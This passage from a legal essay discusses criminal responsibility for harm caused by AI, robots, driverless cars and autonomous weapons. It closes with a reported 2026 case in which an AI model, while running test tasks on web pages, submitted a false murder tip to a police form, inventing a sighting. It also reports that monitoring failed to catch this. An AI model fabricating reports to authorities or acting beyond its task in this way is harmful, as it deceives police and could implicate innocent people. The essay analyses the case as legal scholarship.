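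The comparison with companies therefore shows that a legal system can treat something non-human as an offender, but not that robots are suitable for this treatment. It carries even less weight in Germany, where criminal law does not punish companies. Quarck denies that companies can act or be guilty, but thinks that sufficiently advanced AI could do both.

Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch make the most careful use of the comparison in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They argue that the law could treat some AI systems as having the functional equivalent of reasoning and decision-making, and so as capable of showing too little regard for people's interests. They think a coherent theory of AI punishment is possible, and that such punishment might deter some people and express society's disapproval. They still reject it because it would require radical legal changes and could be costly.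 They think modest reforms of the criminal law for humans, perhaps with wider civil liability, would deal with the problem better.

### What surveys can show

If guilt depends on what people attribute to robots, asking people about their views should help. Weigend cites a 2021 study by Gabriel Lima, Meeyoung Cha, Chihyung Jeon and colleagues, *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. He reports that a fairly large share of the public supports punishing robots, although many people realise that punishing a machine could not achieve the normal purposes of punishment.

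This seems at first to support Simmler and Markwalder. On their theory, it does not matter much whether the robot suffers or improves, because punishment is addressed to everyone else. People who want to punish a robot that cannot learn from punishment may simply want someone to say that the harm was wrong.

But people can want to punish something without regarding it as a person, as when they kick a car that will not start. A more informative survey would ask whether respondents thought the robot had made a mistake of its own or had malfunctioned, whether they would trust the rule less if nothing happened to the robot, and whether they would still want to punish it after a court had convicted its manufacturer. If the conviction removed their wish to punish the robot, they had probably been blaming it in place of someone else.

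Even if a clear majority of people blamed robots, that would not settle the matter under the functional theory. Simmler and Markwalder follow Jakobs in holding that the limits of criminal liability depend on what is necessary to maintain trust in the norms, not on what good citizens think. Surveys of whether people blame robots can hardly show that this trust would suffer if the law did not hold robots liable.

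German supporters of machine punishment disagree about what the public wants. Lisa Möllenbeck, in a 2025 thesis on criminal law for machines, sees a human need to punish AI and a "retribution gap" where the law fails to meet it. Schiemann (2026), reviewing the thesis in *Lisa Möllenbeck*, doubts that this need exists. Quarck, by contrast, worries that most people may consider an intelligent agent unpunishable because it is "only a machine", and hopes this impression will fade as AI becomes more advanced and more common.

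### German opinion in 2026

Möllenbeck and Quarck are in a minority. Spilgies reports that most scholars who have written German-language books on the subject reject criminal responsibility for AI itself, both under present law and as a reform, and that most criminal lawyers agree. His list runs from 2021 to 2025 and includes a 2025 book by Simmler on responsibility when humans and machines work together. Simmler's inclusion suggests that one can believe society might someday make robots guilty and still advise against making them criminally liable now.

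Spilgies plainly dislikes Quarck's enthusiasm for punishment, but his main criticism, that Quarck contradicts himself, is hard to answer. Quarck says that programmers can prevent surprising behaviour when he wants to calm fears about dangerous AI, but he treats the behaviour as unpredictable when he needs a responsibility gap. He also assumes that autonomous robots are not determined at all when he argues that AI can be guilty. Yet in discussing punishment, he recommends reprogramming them, which he expects to work better than any attempt to reform a human.

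Neither dissenter ends up defending criminal punishment. Quarck concedes at the end of his thesis that a sanction against AI may not be a criminal penalty, and suggests preventive measures or a new type of sanction instead. Möllenbeck settles on reprogramming, carried out by the state or by the manufacturer on the state's orders, and classes it as a disciplinary measure. Schiemann objects that disciplinary law protects institutions, such as the civil service, from breaches of duty by their own members, and that a robot is not a member of any such institution. She prefers another of Möllenbeck's suggestions, a form of liability law combined with a right of control.

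## Whether harm with no guilty party is acceptable

With the machine ruled out as a defendant, prosecutors have to look at its operators. Gless and colleagues reject two rules for judging them. One rule would excuse operators altogether, because a learning machine acts on its own. The other would convict them whenever the machine kills someone, because anyone who releases such a machine can foresee that it will sometimes do harm.

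### The tiger and the car

Gless and colleagues argue that the operators of a learning machine cannot use its unpredictability as an excuse, because that unpredictability is what gives them duties of care. They compare the operator to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. If the tiger kills people in the street, the manager cannot defend himself by saying that tigers are wild animals and nobody can control them, since that was the reason to keep the cage shut.

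Operators might make the subtler argument that a machine's own decision came between their conduct and the harm. If A carelessly injures V in a road accident, and V dies in hospital because B sets fire to the building, the law may well not attribute the death to A, because B's free act came in between. The maker of a self-driving car that suddenly swerves onto the pavement could say the same of the car's decision. Gless and colleagues reply that the swerve may look like the car's own decision and still result from bad programming. They add that a court can convict B but not the car, so if this defence were accepted, nobody would answer even for serious harm, and public support for robots might collapse.

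Convicting operators of every death would go too far in the other direction. If even the greatest care could not protect a manufacturer from prosecution, robots would soon disappear from the market, along with their benefits. Gless and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the duty of care to what the best available knowledge and technology allow. Manufacturers would have to test their machines extensively, monitor how they learn, and react at once to reports of harm. If a new car occasionally malfunctions for no apparent reason, and reprogramming does not help, the manufacturer must take it off the market. A manufacturer that keeps selling the car may be guilty of negligent or even intentional homicide if it later kills someone.

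If a manufacturer has done all this and the car still kills a pedestrian, Gless and colleagues would attribute the death to "society", which has agreed to accept the remaining danger. German lawyers call this permitted risk. Some treat it as a justification, like self-defence, but Gless and colleagues prefer to say that the manufacturer breached no duty. They think it would be hard to tell injured people that the harm was justified and that they must put up with it.

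They thus use the responsibility gap to argue against one rule and then accept a smaller gap under another. The two positions are compatible, because a blanket exemption would also protect a manufacturer that skipped the tests, whereas their own rule protects only a careful one. Convicting a careful manufacturer would violate the principle of no punishment without culpability. But the gap itself adds little to the argument. If the lack of a culprit were intolerable in itself, it would be just as intolerable after years of testing. The better objection to a blanket exemption is that it lets careless people off, which the tiger example illustrates without any reference to a gap.

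No amount of monitoring would excuse the zoo manager who let the tiger out, because he should not have opened the cage at all. A carmaker that cannot fully control its car could likewise keep it off the road. But society expects to gain something from self-driving cars, as Gless and colleagues say openly, and they would demand more care from the makers of less useful robots, such as toys. The German parliament made this kind of choice in 2021 when it allowed driverless cars in approved areas under remote technical supervision.

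Victims can still receive compensation if society accepts the risk. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product whose manufacturer can be liable for defects without being at fault. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### Whether driverless cars reduce harm

The case for permitting the risk depends on evidence that Gless and colleagues did not yet have. They noted that 3,377 people had died on German roads in 2014, mostly because of human failure, and thought that self-driving cars "might indeed" reduce the overall harm. Germany's Federal Statistical Office counted 2,770 deaths in 2024, about 18 per cent fewer, when almost no driverless cars were on German roads. The harm caused by human drivers can change, so driverless cars have to be compared with today's drivers rather than those of 2014.

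The best evidence comes from the United States. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates* (2025), Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Waymo studied 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's later figures, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, show roughly 90 per cent fewer serious crashes.

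These large differences make the premise much stronger than it was in 2016. They are weaker evidence about deaths, because Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, and one would expect only one or two deaths over 127 million miles even with human drivers. The figures also describe one company's taxis in a few American cities. Another manufacturer could not rely on them to show that its own car was worth the risk, and no one could use a good average to excuse ignoring a known defect.

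### Punishing the company

When a car kills someone because its operators were careless, prosecutors may be unable to identify who was careless. In his 2024 chapter, Weigend considers whether a state could punish the company instead.

The most drastic version of corporate liability would treat robots like employees and hold the company responsible for whatever they do wrong. Weigend acknowledges that this would give companies a strong incentive to monitor their robots and prevent them from escaping liability by replacing workers with machines. But a robot does nothing blameworthy that the law could attribute to the company, so the company would be guilty merely because harm had occurred. He finds this difficult to reconcile with European ideas of criminal justice. He prefers to blame the company for organising itself badly, much as one blames a dog's owner for failing to train or supervise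 it.

He sets three conditions. First, the company must have had control over the robot. Following the American legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, he defines control as the power to design the robot, modify it, override its decisions or switch it off. Second, the robot must have been working for the company's benefit. Third, the company must have been at least negligent, meaning that proper diligence would have prevented the harm.

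Suppose a taxi company owns the car that learned to misread dirty give-way signs and, according to its records, nobody had checked for six months what its cars were learning. Any of forty engineers could have checked, and each says it was someone else's job. A court could not convict any of them on that evidence, but under Weigend's proposal it could convict the company if a check would have revealed the problem.

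Weigend says that his special rule would apply, among other cases, where the harm resulted from the car's "unforeseeable defective self-teaching", which seems to conflict with the requirement of negligence. He most likely means that the particular error may be unforeseeable as long as the company was careless about supervising the learning process. The taxi company, for example, could have checked what the car was learning, even though it could not have predicted the trouble with the signs.

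Weigend also has serious doubts about punishing companies. He questions whether something that has no conscience and cannot feel guilt can be morally blamed, which is also his objection to punishing robots. He reports the further criticism that shareholders, creditors and employees suffer for the faults of managers. He calls the conflict between these objections and the practical case for punishing companies insoluble, leaves the choice to politics, and then assumes that a state has chosen to punish companies. The proposal is therefore advice to countries that already do so, and gives Germany no new reason to join them.

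Even in those countries, the proposal would not cover harm from a machine that goes wrong despite everyone's care, because it deals with a different problem, that of too many possible culprits. If the taxi company had checked its cars properly and the error had not shown up, it would have committed no offence. The proposal also would not help if the car belonged to a private owner and none of the companies behind it had been careless. Weigend accepts this because he thinks strict criminal liability would hold back useful technology.

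### Autonomous weapons

The gap is wider in war because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, whereas a careless carmaker can be guilty of negligent homicide. Marta Bo explains in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that accidents with military AI fall outside the definitions of war crimes if the humans involved had neither intent nor knowledge. If an officer launches an autonomous weapon and it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the officer has not intentionally attacked civilians and may escape conviction for a war crime, even if the officer should have tested the weapon more thoroughly.

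Military commanders can be liable for crimes that they should have known their forces were committing. But this rule requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a weapon is not a subordinate. In his 2023 article, Weigend considers command responsibility, individual liability and "meaningful human control", and finds that none of them closes the responsibility gap. He concludes that lawyers should stop trying to close it by expanding criminal liability, and that states should instead impose strict duties on those who develop, test and supervise the weapons, so that fewer weapons malfunction.

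This is sensible, but someone has to enforce the duties. *I Plead Ignorance*, an article on criminal liability for autonomous weapons, points out that under the present rules, users are safer from prosecution if they don't investigate a first incident. An investigation may show them that the weapon is unreliable, and this knowledge could make the next unlawful strike a crime. A duty to investigate would therefore need its own penalty, which applies whether or not anyone dies later.

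In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow drew the more radical conclusion that it would be wrong to use a weapon that really chooses its own targets. He argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, because the enemy is owed at least that. With such a weapon, he thought, it is unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a choice neither controlled, and pointless to blame the machine, which cannot suffer punishment.

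Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, disagrees. In a 2023 article that Bo discusses, he points out that wars already involve deaths for which nobody is guilty. A reliable cruise missile may malfunction and kill civilians, or a soldier may attack a vehicle, honestly believing it is an enemy tank. Heller argues that the gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one. He expects it to be smaller, because the machines will identify targets more accurately.

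Heller's examples are a serious problem for Sparrow. If a death without a culprit is enough to make a weapon impermissible, armies would have to give up cruise missiles too. Sparrow could reply that the officer who fires a missile chooses its target and knowingly accepts a small risk of malfunction. But an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon with a known error rate also knowingly accepts a risk, so the two cases differ at most in degree.

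Bo questions Heller's comparison of human and machine errors, because armies mostly use AI in combination with people and it is often impossible to say whether an error was human or mechanical. She cites a report in which a source said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by Lavender, an Israeli system, before authorising a strike. Heller's prediction that the gap will shrink is hard to test, because there are no good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets. Bo also denies that the existing gap is inevitable, because calling something a "mistake" can hide failures throughout the targeting process. She expects failures of supervision and risks that people knowingly took to matter more in law.

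None of this revives Sparrow's argument for a ban, but it does count against treating the present number of unpunished deaths as a standard of what is acceptable. Weigend's position fits best with a modest version of both views, in which some deaths will have no culprit, as Heller says, but states must first do what they can to prevent them.

Pedestrians put at risk by driverless cars also benefit if the streets become safer, but civilians in a war zone may get nothing except risk from the enemy's new weapon, unless it is more accurate. The argument that society has accepted the danger in return for the benefits is therefore much weaker when the people in danger belong to a different society.

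### The wish for a culprit

People may refuse to accept a death without a culprit even if the law has good reasons to accept it. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the Irish legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher calls this mismatch the retribution gap. He argues that people strongly want to punish someone for serious harm, and that robots will increasingly cause harm for which nobody deserves punishment. He warns that people may look for scapegoats or lose confidence in the law. He also sees an opportunity for reformers who want criminal justice to depend less on retribution.

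Scapegoating is a real danger, because people who want to punish someone but have no guilty party can easily blame whoever was nearest to the machine. Bo cites research on aviation accidents which found that people kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. In the Uber case, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been careless, but American accident investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures, and no one at the company was convicted.

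It is unclear whether the wish to blame someone should decide if such harm is acceptable. Suppose driverless cars would reduce German road deaths from 2,770 a year to 500, but no one would be to blame for any of the 500. Anyone who rejected the cars for that reason would have to believe that being able to blame someone matters more than saving 2,270 lives a year. Few people would say so, although the families of the 500 might understandably feel differently.

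Danaher later defended some responsibility gaps as valuable in themselves. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) considers decisions where every option involves a serious moral loss, as when a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Making such a choice can be a heavy burden, and the person who makes it may be blamed whatever they decide. Danaher thinks it can be better to leave some of these decisions to a machine. The manufacturer of a car that overlooks a sign cannot use this argument, because stopping would have wronged nobody. Even in the hospital, someone has to decide which criteria the machine applies. Weigend's reason for tolerating a gap, that a person who took all due care has done nothing to deserve punishment, is simpler and covers more cases.

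### A false murder tip

A recent case shows that a responsibility gap can also appear when people may not have taken enough care. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

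The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never been forwarded to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

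Weigend does not appear to have written about the case, so applying his view to it is an extrapolation. On his account, the model could not be guilty, for the same reasons that other machines today cannot be. That leaves the people at Anthropic as the possible guilty parties. They had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny reports that their instructions did not rule out submitting forms. This was arguably careless, since forms on random websites will sometimes go to the police, a hospital or a court.

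But carelessness is not enough for this offence. Pennsylvania's law on false reports punishes people who pretend to give the police information about a crime when they know they have none. Its more serious variant requires knowingly giving false information to implicate another person. German law also punishes false reports only if the person making them knows they are false. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, so a prosecutor could not convict them of false reporting.

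Weigend's proposal for companies would not change this by itself. Anthropic controlled the model and was using it for its own purposes, and a court might find the company negligent. But negligence can support a conviction only where the law makes the negligent conduct a crime, as it does for killing or injuring someone but not for sending the police a false tip.

Legislators could extend the offence to negligent reports, but that would risk prosecuting honest witnesses who misremember what they saw, and the police depend on their reports. A separate duty for those who run AI agents would be safer. It could require them to block submissions to police and emergency services during tests, keep records of what their agents send, and report mistakes promptly. This is close to what Weigend recommends for weapons. After the incident, Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations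 until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. A legal duty could have required that check before the tests began and penalised skipping it, even if every false tip went to the spam folder.
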